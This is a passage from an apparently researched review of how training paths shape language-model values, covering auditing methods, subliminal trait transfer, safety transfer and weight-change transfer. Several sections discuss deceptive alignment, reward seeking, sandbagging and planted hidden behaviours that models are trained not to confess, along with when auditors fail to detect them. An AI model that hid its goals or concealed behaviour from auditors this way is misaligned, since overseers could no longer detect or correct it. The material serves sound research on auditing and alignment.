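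Training on correctness doesn't have this effect on every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), a researcher who posts as vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on automatically checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in both their starting weights and their training, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

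### Whether changing the data changes the objective

A critic could object that many of these experiments changed the objective after all. The fine-tuning loss depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so a different prompt gives a different loss. The main comparisons can be sorted by what stayed the same:

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Same final objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues, two kinds of training | Honest answers and starting model | Prompt | No |
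| Azarbal and colleagues, several models | Honest answers and prompt | Starting model | Yes |
| Wichers and colleagues | Example answers | Prompt | No |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | Ambiguous fine-tuning examples | Earlier documents | Yes |
| Africa and Mani, base and Instruct | Consistency methods | Starting model | Same formula, but each model writes its own target answers |
| Soubki and colleagues | Reward for correct answers | Accuracy of the hints | Same reward, different prompts |
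| Højmark and colleagues | Training run and test documents | Amount of training | Not tested, since all checkpoints come from one run |

The objection is correct for the experiments that changed the prompt. They held fixed the judgement about which answers belonged in the training data. They still show that the same judgements can produce a model that hacks more or one that hacks less. This matters because developers who try to specify values mostly specify such judgements, through a grader or a set of approved answers.

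Midtraining is a harder case for the critic, because the fine-tuning loss and examples stay the same and only the starting weights differ. One could still combine both stages into a single objective that covers the documents and the examples. Training on a shuffled mixture of the two would test this. If the model learned the same values from the mixture, the documents would just be more data, and the order would not matter. If it learned different values, a description of the combined objective would also have to state which came first, and that order is part of the training path.

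The objection fails for the data that a policy generates during reinforcement learning. The objective there is the expected reward over a set of prompts, which is defined for any policy, regardless of the answers it sampled during training. Two runs with the same prompts and reward therefore have the same objective, even if they train on entirely different answers. If those answers counted as part of the objective, every run would have its own objective, which nobody could write down until the run was over. The objective would then determine a model's values by definition, but a developer could not use it to specify them in advance.

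## Auditing models that pass the same tests and then diverge

An auditor usually receives a finished model and tests how it behaves. Two models can get the same results on those tests and still respond differently to further training, if their earlier training left differences that the tests miss.

### Six branches of one model

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro built models of this kind for *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen with a different filter, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic lessons. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then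 went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, followed by direct preference optimisation on 60,000 comparisons that rewarded helpful answers.

After fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, averaged over three test sets. The two also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general capability, and all six branches were within a few points. These results gave no reason to prefer the safety branch to the web branch.

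To see what happened next, the researchers measured refusal erosion:

erosion = refusal rate after fine-tuning − refusal rate after the next stage

Preference optimisation removed 32.2 points of refusal from the web branch and 24.0 from the safety branch, which left them at about 57% and 64%. The comparisons didn't target refusal, so both losses were side effects. The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed the next stage or the model (all figures are averages over three seeds):

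| Next stage | Model | Lost by web branch | Lost by safety branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation, AI-scored comparisons | OLMo-2-1B | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Preference optimisation, votes by people | OLMo-2-1B | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | OLMo-2-1B | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, arithmetic puzzles | OLMo-2-1B | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Preference optimisation, AI-scored comparisons | Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

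In both reinforcement learning tasks, the two branches learned the arithmetic equally well, so the safety branch didn't keep its refusals by learning less. The Pythia result is weaker evidence because the safety branch started almost five points lower there.

The order of the text mattered as much as its content. Two more branches were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web pages, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three test sets, refusal fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first, much like in branches never trained on it. Copying refusal phrases can't easily explain the protection, because the writing about norms contained more of them and gave no consistent protection.

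The effect shrank as the final window became a smaller share of training. The safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when the window had 1% as many tokens as the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% (with a large spread between seeds), and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. Developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens, so a final window of 500 million would probably have little effect on a released model, though a longer one might have more.

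The experiment also measured something narrower than values. The safety branch refused harmless requests more often too, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. Results on the sycophancy and personality tests changed with the scoring method.

The later training was identical, so the difference between the branches must have been in their weights. An auditor with the weights could have found it by running the next training stage as a trial and measuring refusal along the way. A probe of the models' internal activations did not cleanly separate the two branches. With a record of what each branch was trained on last, the auditor would have known that a trial was worth running.

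### Reading the objective from the checkpoints

Intermediate checkpoints can also help an auditor work out what a reward is teaching. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a method called Obj-Disco that collects answers to the same prompts from a series of checkpoints. A language model reads these answers and suggests what is changing, for example that they are getting longer. The method turns each suggestion into a score between 0 and 1 and keeps the one that most improves its prediction of the reward. In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum:

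reward ≈ c₁ × score₁ + c₂ × score₂ + …

Obj-Disco then looks for prompts where the prediction is still poor and repeats the search on them. Other language models check that each description is clear enough to use for scoring answers. The method also drops any objective whose score doesn't follow a steady trend across the checkpoints.

Chen and colleagues used Obj-Disco to audit a public reward model meant to make dialogue more helpful, and found that training with this reward model also made the policy more willing to discuss illegal or unethical acts. Obj-Disco identified a misaligned objective of some kind in 58.8% of 34 trials, compared with 44.1% for a method that chose from 15 objectives written by people.

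In a separate comparison, Obj-Disco found misaligned behaviour in three of four trials with all the checkpoints, and in one of four with only the first and last. This is weak evidence, because even if the extra checkpoints made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about one time in four. Checkpoints are also not enough by themselves. A simpler method that showed a language model the checkpoints' answers to randomly chosen prompts found nothing misaligned in any of the 34 trials, so much of Obj-Disco's success must come from its search for unexplained reward.

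This method uses the training path as evidence about the objective, so checkpoints would be useful even if every run on the same reward produced the same model. But it also requires the reward's scores, which a developer has and an outside auditor may not.

### Which questions a model gives way on

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks sycophancy through 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. In each trial, the model reads a short first-person account, such as one by a narrator who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark. Huang and Cai measure how much more often the model abandons the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral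 remark.

In most model lines, models already abandoned verdicts before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the extra rate of abandoned verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when data containing instructions was added in a late stage of pretraining. Between the end of pretraining and the released model, the average rate typically changed by about 11 points, rising in some lines and falling in others.

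Models built on the same base can, however, differ widely in which questions they give way on. Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model, for example, are both released models built on Llama 3.1. When the user disagreed about the peanuts, the probability that the model abandoned its verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% for Instruct.

To find out where such patterns come from, the researchers predicted each released model's pattern from other checkpoints. They first used only how the other checkpoint behaved without pressure, then added how it behaved under pressure, and calculated

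I = 1 − (prediction error with the pressure results) / (prediction error without them)

on questions they had kept out of the fitting. A value of 0 means that the pressure results add nothing, and 1 means that they remove all the remaining error. For six models that shared a base with others, the model's own checkpoint after preference optimisation scored between 0.85 and 0.98 on the moral accounts. The best checkpoint from a sibling, a model trained from the same base along another route, reached at most 0.44, and the base itself at most 0.15.

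This matters to an auditor who can examine only some of the questions. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which Tülu 3 70B gave way most. A list based on its own preference-stage checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list based on a sibling and the 20% expected from random guessing.

The 90% is less impressive than it looks because the reinforcement learning that followed usually changed the pattern very little. The preference-stage checkpoint was therefore nearly the finished model, which the auditor could have tested directly. The poor result for siblings matters more in practice, because developers often release several models from one base, and an audit of one is an unreliable guide to where the others will fail.

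### What auditors find in the finished model

Other audits have made progress without checkpoints. In an auditing game, one group plants a hidden objective in a model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which three of four teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit its reward. In another game, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

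Human teams can't play the same auditing game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated it. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool uses a second language model to write many passages of plain text for the target to continue outside the chat format, where the target may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

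So the finished model is often enough, but success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average success across tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Fine-tuning on answers that didn't confess | 51.3% |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Training that also penalised confessions | 22.2% |

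Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours, and the investigator saw only the finished models, but what it could find depended largely on the training path. A record of that path would help an auditor choose tools, because plain-text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group, while on the second no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

These percentages are specific to the set-up. The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. But behaviours that researchers plant through narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that develop gradually in ordinary training.

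The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it could read summaries of 50 suspicious conversations with the target, partly because it followed up on the summaries instead of exploring for itself. A large archive of checkpoints could distract an auditor in the same way.

A model's openness about its reasoning also affects how much an auditor can learn from conversation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions, then had an AI auditor look for them. When the auditor had no access to the models' internals, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning when acting on it.

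Sometimes an auditor can detect harmful training from only two points on the training path. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares the change in weights between a trusted base model and its fine-tuned version with changes from known harmful and harmless training. In one test, this method would have ranked a harmfully trained model above a harmless one in about 99% of pairs. The auditor doesn't have to question the model or see its training data, but does need a trusted base and examples of the kind of harm in question.

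### Good behaviour for different reasons

A model that deliberately hides its aims would be much harder to audit. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training. The first has the goals people intended. The second has the goal of finding out what people intend and doing it. The third, the deceptively aligned model, has a different goal and behaves well so that training doesn't change that goal before the model can safely act on it. Tests of behaviour during training can't distinguish the three, so which one developers get depends on which kind the training process tends to produce.

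In Hubinger's account of high path dependence, a model starts with proxies, which are rough goals that correlate with the intended one, like running to the right in the coin game. Training improves these proxies and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time. He therefore expects a model to learn how its own training works before its proxies are accurate. The model then has information about what its developers want that its goals don't reflect, and training can raise its score by making it use that information.

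One way to do this is to replace the proxies with the aim of doing whatever the developers want. But that aim has to point at exactly the right thing. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. The other way is to extend the existing proxies into long-term goals. The model can then work out that it should behave well now to protect those goals later. Hubinger thinks this change is smaller and improves the score at once, so training is more likely to make it. Afterwards, almost any long-term goal leads to the same good behaviour, so training puts little pressure on the model to change the one it has.

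Under low path dependence, Hubinger expects training to settle on a simple solution. An aligned model has to store either a description of what people want or a precise way of finding it. A deceptive model can store any simple long-term goal and work out the rest from its knowledge of the world. It has to do more reasoning each time it acts, which is a disadvantage if training favours fast solutions, but he thinks simplicity matters more.

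Hubinger concludes that deception is the likely outcome in both cases, though he describes the talk as a simplified story. He argues that certain tendencies exist but has no estimate of how strong they are. Overcoming the problem might take ten bits of selection, which means choosing the best of about a thousand models, or it might take ten thousand bits, which would make selection hopeless.

If training is highly path dependent, auditors should inspect the model early, while it has only proxy goals and no reason to hide them. If path dependence is low, they would learn more from studying other finished models that went through similar training. In either case, Hubinger warns against training a model until an auditor's tools stop detecting deception, because the model may only get better at hiding it.

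### The order of learning

David Wheaton accepts that deceptive alignment is possible but disputes the order of events. *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (2023), which he published as DavidW, names four things a model needs before it can be deceptively aligned:

- It pursues goals.
- Its goals extend into the long term, beyond the current training episode.
- It understands the goal its developers are training it towards.
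- It knows that it is in training and that training can change its goals.

Wheaton's argument depends on whether a model understands the training goal before it begins to pursue goals of its own. If it does, training can direct it at that goal, and no separate proxy has to form. Even if a proxy forms first, the model may for a time understand the training goal but not yet have long-term goals or know that it is in training. During that time it has no reason to pretend, so its mistakes are visible and training can correct them. The danger comes when the model develops long-term goals and learns that it is in training before it understands what its developers want, or at about the same time.

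In a longer version, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that the dangerous orders are unlikely. During pretraining, language models learn about instructions and ethics from enormous amounts of text, but they are unlikely to develop long-term goals or awareness of being in training. A model should therefore already have a fair idea of the intended goal by the time fine-tuning gives it goals.

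Two objections weaken this argument. First, a model might store an accurate description of what people want without using it to choose its actions. Second, the goal that training rewards may differ from the intended one, since people sometimes reward flattery or well-presented mistakes. A model that learned the rewarded goal perfectly would seek approval and would mislead people when that earned a better rating. Wheaton sets aside models that pursue reward directly, but the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested moved in roughly that direction.

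Researchers could measure the order of learning, unlike most of what this debate is about. They could test a series of checkpoints to find when the model can explain what its developers want, when it starts to pursue goals over long tasks, and when it recognises that it is in training. Results from early checkpoints would be the most trustworthy, because a model that doesn't yet know about its training has no reason to hide anything from its developers.

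### When an early checkpoint predicts the final model

An early checkpoint is a good guide to a property of the final model if the property has already formed and the remaining training changes it little. Sycophancy illustrates both conditions. When training included fine-tuning and preference optimisation, the base model's behaviour predicted almost nothing about which questions the released model would give in on. But Huang and Cai also studied five OLMo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For these, the same kind of measure of how well the base model predicted the final one ranged from 0.33 to 0.94, presumably because the shorter route changed less.

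A model can pass an audit halfway through fine-tuning and still become misaligned by the end. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment typically appears late, after the model has learned 75% to 100% of the task. This late onset also helps developers, because one who saves checkpoints often could choose a checkpoint that has learned the task but is not yet misaligned.

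It is hard to know in advance how closely spaced the checkpoints need to be. The researchers had no intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they tried to create some by fine-tuning it on successive portions of the data. Small portions produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped past the transition.

Even a checkpoint taken just before the last training stage can be a poor guide to the final model when that stage affects the property indirectly. In the OLMo-2 experiment, the safety branch's refusal rate was about one point below the web branch's before preference optimisation and about seven points above it afterwards. For properties like this, the auditor needs to know how the model responds to training as well as how it behaves now.

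### What to record, and what it costs

*Similar Models Learn Differently* asks developers to report what a checkpoint was trained on last alongside its test scores. The other audits suggest a somewhat longer record:

| What to keep | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The last data before each stage, and its share of all training | Decide whether to run the next stage as a trial |
| The order of the stages and the starting checkpoint of each | Judge whether an audit of a related model still applies |
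| The type of training data, with any system prompts | Choose suitable tools and recreate the conditions of training |
| The weights of the base and of the model after each stage | Compare changes in weights and find where a behaviour first appeared |
| Closely spaced checkpoints from reinforcement learning, with the reward used | Work out what the reward was teaching |
| Random seeds and the results of repeated runs | Separate effects of the path from chance |

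Most of this is text and takes up almost no space. The weights are larger but still manageable to store. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes, and 20 of them take 2.8 terabytes. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's running averages. Adam keeps two for each weight, usually at four bytes each, which brings the total to about 700 gigabytes per checkpoint. To limit storage, a developer could save the full state only at the end of each stage.

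Testing the checkpoints takes more effort than keeping them. In *AuditBench*, the investigator wrote 25,000 tokens in each of 16 runs, or 400,000 tokens for each combination of model and tool. Repeating that on 20 checkpoints would take 8 million tokens per tool, not counting the tested models' replies. Chen and colleagues list the compute required as one of the main limitations of their method. Running the next stage of training as a trial could take as much compute as the stage itself. A partial run might be enough, since the safety branch in the OLMo-2 experiment overtook the web branch before preference optimisation had finished.

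Many early checkpoints come from before the model learned to refuse harmful requests, so a developer may be willing to show them to an auditor but not to publish them. Even developers of open models don't publish every checkpoint. Huang and Cai could not fully trace some changes in sycophancy because no public checkpoint existed from the stage when those changes occurred. If a developer didn't save a checkpoint, the only way to recover it is to repeat the run, and a repeat that doesn't reproduce every detail may produce different intermediate models.

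## Passing values from one model to another

Developers replace their models often, and they usually want the new model to have the old one's values. They can carry over a written statement of those values, the data used to teach them, the old model's answers, or the change that training made to its weights.

These ways of passing on values preserve different amounts of the old model's training path. A written statement preserves almost none of it. A training set preserves the examples and perhaps their order. The old model's answers can reflect anything that shaped it, including things nobody noticed. The change in weights is the sum of every training step, but it doesn't include the order of the steps or the starting weights.

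### One constitution for three models

A written statement describes what a model should do without specifying how. The learned intrinsic rewards in the grid worlds had a similar advantage, and they worked for new kinds of agents where copied policies failed.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to take on each of 11 characters, such as a sarcastic one and one that puts the flourishing of humanity first. They described each character in a constitution of about ten first-person sentences and used the same constitutions for all three models. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in view, while the model in training answered them without it. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer GLM 4.5 Air's answers to its own. Finally,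 each model wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in its new character and was trained on them.

To compare the results, the researchers gave a model two words for traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model then guessed the chosen trait from the model's answer. From 25,000 such trials, they ranked about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on a constitution about love for all living beings.

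Some of this agreement may come from GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote the preferred answers for all three models. Using a different teacher for each model would show how much the constitution contributes by itself. The researchers also revised the constitutions after testing models from earlier training runs, so wording that works for these three models may need changes for a fourth.

The new characters were firmer in Llama and Gemma than in Qwen. In one test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier's score for recognising the trained character, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma but 0.86 for Qwen. As a side effect, training on the constitution about human flourishing lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.9%. Llama's score fell by three points and Gemma's hardly changed.

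### Training on one value changes others

Training data meant to teach one value can also affect values it doesn't cover. For example, earlier research found that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They used four base models, two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Qwen 3. For each of 49 values, they trained one copy of every base model with direct preference optimisation and another with supervised fine-tuning. They then tested the copies on 11,188 situations in which two values recommend different actions.

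Let a be a model's average score for following some value before training on another value, and a′ its score afterwards. The effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

A rise from 60% to 70% gives 0.25, because it closes a quarter of the remaining gap. A fall from 60% to 45% gives −0.25.

The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects: its correlation with G was only 0.05. The best predictors used the model's internal activations or gradients on examples of each value in use, and reached 0.45. A developer therefore can't tell from reading a constitution which of its values will strengthen or weaken each other in training.

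Liu and colleagues found that different base models produced closely matching patterns of similarity between values. Across the eight combinations of base model and training method, the average correlation between these patterns was 0.84. With preference optimisation, the correlations between different base models were 0.88 to 0.93. The correlations between the two methods on the same base model were 0.82 to 0.89, so changing the method made at least as much difference as changing the model.

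These correlations compare how models represent values, not the effects of training. The representations predict those effects only moderately well, so the effects could differ more between models than the representations do. But one result suggests that the effects are partly shared. The researchers used one Olmo model's activations to sort values into four groups. In both Qwen models, these groups matched the values' actual training effects better than two existing classifications did.

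Side effects measured on one base model are therefore a useful first guess about the side effects on another. They cannot replace a new test, because the starting weights also affect what a model learns from the data, as they did with the reward models built on Llama and Gemma.

### Traits hidden in unrelated answers

A student model can acquire a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when those outputs never mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they prompted a teacher to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The student sometimes acquired the trait, but the trait largely failed to transfer when teacher and student came from different base models.

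*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose cats in 3.1% of answers. The figure was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher and 91.1% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student with the same starting weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step, which changes its weights by Δ_T. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. The theorem states that the student's change, Δ_S, can't point away from the teacher's. With squared error, the reason fits on one line:

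Δ_S · Δ_T = β‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

J describes how the outputs on these inputs respond to each weight, so JΔ_T is how far the teacher's outputs have moved from the student's. The student's step size is β. Because the teacher's step lowered the teacher's loss, a small step in a similar direction lowers that loss for the student too, or at worst leaves it about the same.

The two-weight model from the first section shows why the starting point matters. A teacher that starts at (0, 0) and learns "(1, 0) gives 2" moves to (2, 0), so it also answers 2 for the unrelated input (1, 1). A student that starts at (0, 0) and trains only on that answer moves to (1, 1). It now gives 1 for (1, 0), halfway to the teacher's answer of 2. But a student that starts at (0, 2) already answers 2 for (1, 1), so training doesn't change it, and its output for (1, 0) stays at 0.

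The same thing happens in a real network, a small image classifier. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify MNIST digits with the first ten. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit or a label in training, yet it classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 seeds. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2%, and one with different starting weights reached 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

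The theorem covers only one step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit classification. When they removed that part of each step, the student's accuracy fell to 10.1%, even though it matched the extra outputs as well as before. Removing it required labelled digits, so a developer could use this defence only against a trait they already knew how to measure.

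### How far hidden traits cross between models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains the effect in language models by a shift in their internal activations. A prompt such as "You love cats" moves the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's activations in a similar one. Other models represent the same trait differently. For instance, shifting OLMo's activations towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with that trait.

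Shared ancestry is not strictly necessary, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, mostly using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They measured how much more probability a student gave to the teacher's favourite animal than a control student trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
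|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and a different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining. Two models that started from the same initial weights but saw the data in a different order passed on far less than two copies of one finished model did. Transfer therefore depends most on the whole pretraining path up to the point where the student begins to learn from the teacher.

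Transfer between unrelated models was usually weak, but the largest gain was 61 points. Many of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so they may overstate the risk in practice.

Ancestry mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In this set-up, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The text contained no animals, but the teacher could still give animal words a higher probability. Leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced transfer, and transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one almost disappeared.

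A teacher's outputs can also reflect aspects of its training that tests of the teacher don't detect. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on invented documents to give them their preference. When each document stated the preference at the start instead of the end, the teacher became about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the bias.

Most of this evidence concerns favourite animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such experiments can't distinguish a student that acquires the teacher's preference from one for which the animal is merely more salient. The trait can also change as it passes to the student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's trait sometimes strengthened a related trait in the student more than it strengthened the same trait.

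Skills can also pass between models this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then used its answers to unrelated instructions to train a fresh copy of the same model. The copy became better at counting letters. A Nemotron student reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

### Safety that lasts through further training

When a teacher's answers concern the value itself, they can carry it between models more openly. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a teacher called SafeLM, whose developers had rewritten unsafe web text before pretraining. The student was SmolLM2, its ordinary counterpart. The researchers measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after they fine-tuned each model on school mathematics:

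| How the model became safe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Learned from SafeLM on SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Learned from a post-trained teacher on its own answers | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Learned from SafeLM on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| SafeLM itself, after post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% |

When the student learned on its own answers, it wrote the text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. This probably worked better because the teacher could correct mistakes that only the student would make. Before the mathematics training, the student that learned on SafeLM's answers looked just as safe.

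The method also worked on Llama models, which belong to another family, though less well. After the mathematics training, harmful requests succeeded 11.6% of the time with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 18.7% after ordinary safety training. Llama also splits text into tokens differently, so ancestry may not be the only reason for the weaker result. With a cruder way of matching the tokens, the rate was 23.6%.

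Even SmolLM2 did not inherit all of the teacher's resistance. When a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful, SmolLM2 was no safer than a model with ordinary safety training, while SafeLM remained much safer.

### Adding a change in weights

A developer can also skip training and add the change in weights directly:

new model = new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the weight changes that had made Llama 3.0 an assistant and added them to the Llama 3.1 base model. The base model's score for following instructions rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant. On competition mathematics it reached only 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for Meta's version.

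Lin and colleagues then tried the method on checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2, fine-tuning each on the same mathematics data. The last checkpoint solved 65.5% of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning. Adding the weight change from fine-tuning a slightly earlier checkpoint raised this to 77.1%, which was better than fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly. Adding the weight change from a much earlier checkpoint lowered it to 19.6%. Both earlier checkpoints came from the same pretraining run as the last one, so common ancestry was not enough for the method to work. They conclude that it works best when the two models are close and a straight line between their weights passes only through models that also work well.

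The effect of a weight change depends on where a network represents each feature. If someone reorders a network's hidden units together with their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, but a weight change made for the old order now alters the wrong units. Separately pretrained networks differ in this way and in more complicated ones. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) reports that adding a weight change from one such network directly to another fails, and that first rotating the change to match the new network works much better.

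In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) extracted a safety-related change in weights by training a deliberately weakened model to behave like its safe original. They added this change to models that others might have fine-tuned from the same original, adjusting only its strength in each layer. Averaged over four tasks, harmful answers fell by 21.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4.4 points for Llama-3-8B. Each of the five models they tested needed its own extracted change.

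One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that values can pass only between models with the same starting weights. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a small edit to a model's weights that strengthens a single "safety direction" in its activations. Swapping these directions between Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters made both models safer, and the smaller one did better with the larger one's direction than with its own. Models of different sizes can't have the same starting weights, but these two come from one family, and the paper leaves open why the swap worked.

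Developers may eventually be able to predict when a transfer will succeed. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) found that a transferred change worked more reliably when it pointed in nearly the same direction as the change the new model would have learned from its own training. Comparing the two requires training the new model anyway, so the comparison is more useful for research than for saving work.

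### What to measure again

Passing on values through weight changes, or through traits hidden in unrelated answers, depends most on the models having shared ancestry. Constitutions, training sets and answers about the value itself depend on it less, probably because most capable models interpret their content in similar ways. A developer can therefore reduce the risk of passing on a teacher's hidden traits by choosing a student with a different base, but can't eliminate it.

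The tests that a new model needs depend on what the developer carried over:

| Carrier | What to measure on the new model |
|---|---|
| Written statement | Whether the values hold when someone pushes the model out of character, and whether its truthfulness has changed |
| Training set | Values that the data did not target, especially in situations where values conflict |
| Teacher's answers | The teacher's other known traits, compared with a control student trained on the answers of the teacher's base model |
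| Change in weights | General ability first, since a poor match can destroy it, then the values themselves |

Whichever carrier the developer uses, the safety tests are worth repeating after a trial run of the next training stage, because differences like those between Shang and colleagues' student models may not appear until then.

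## Whether the path can be written into a specification of values

Developers who pass on values as a written statement omit most of the training path. A critic could reply that they only need a fuller statement, because some extra term in the objective would have had the same effect on the old model as the path did. On this view, the path is just a part of the objective that nobody had written down.

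### Where a path becomes a penalty

For some simple models the critic is provably right. The two-weight model that started at (2, −2) ended at (3, −1), as the nearest-solution rule that Vicol and colleagues use predicts. For a linear model with squared loss and more weights than examples,

final w = the w that minimises ‖w − w₀‖² among all w with Xw = y

where X holds the inputs, y the answers and w₀ the starting weights. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that the step size and the choice of batches don't affect this end point. A developer could therefore forget about the start at (2, −2) and minimise

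(a + b − 2)² + ε[(a − 2)² + (b + 2)²]

with a very small ε. This loss has a single minimum, very close to (3, −1), and any optimiser that converges will find it from any start. Researchers call the original effect implicit regularisation, because training favours some solutions over others as if the loss contained a penalty.

Stopping early also acts much like a penalty, in this case on large weights. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare the two for linear models that start at zero. Let s measure how much the inputs vary in some direction. After k steps of size α, the model has learned this share of the full solution in that direction:

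1 − (1 − αs)ᵏ

If it trains to the end with a penalty λ‖w‖² instead, it learns

s / (s + λ)

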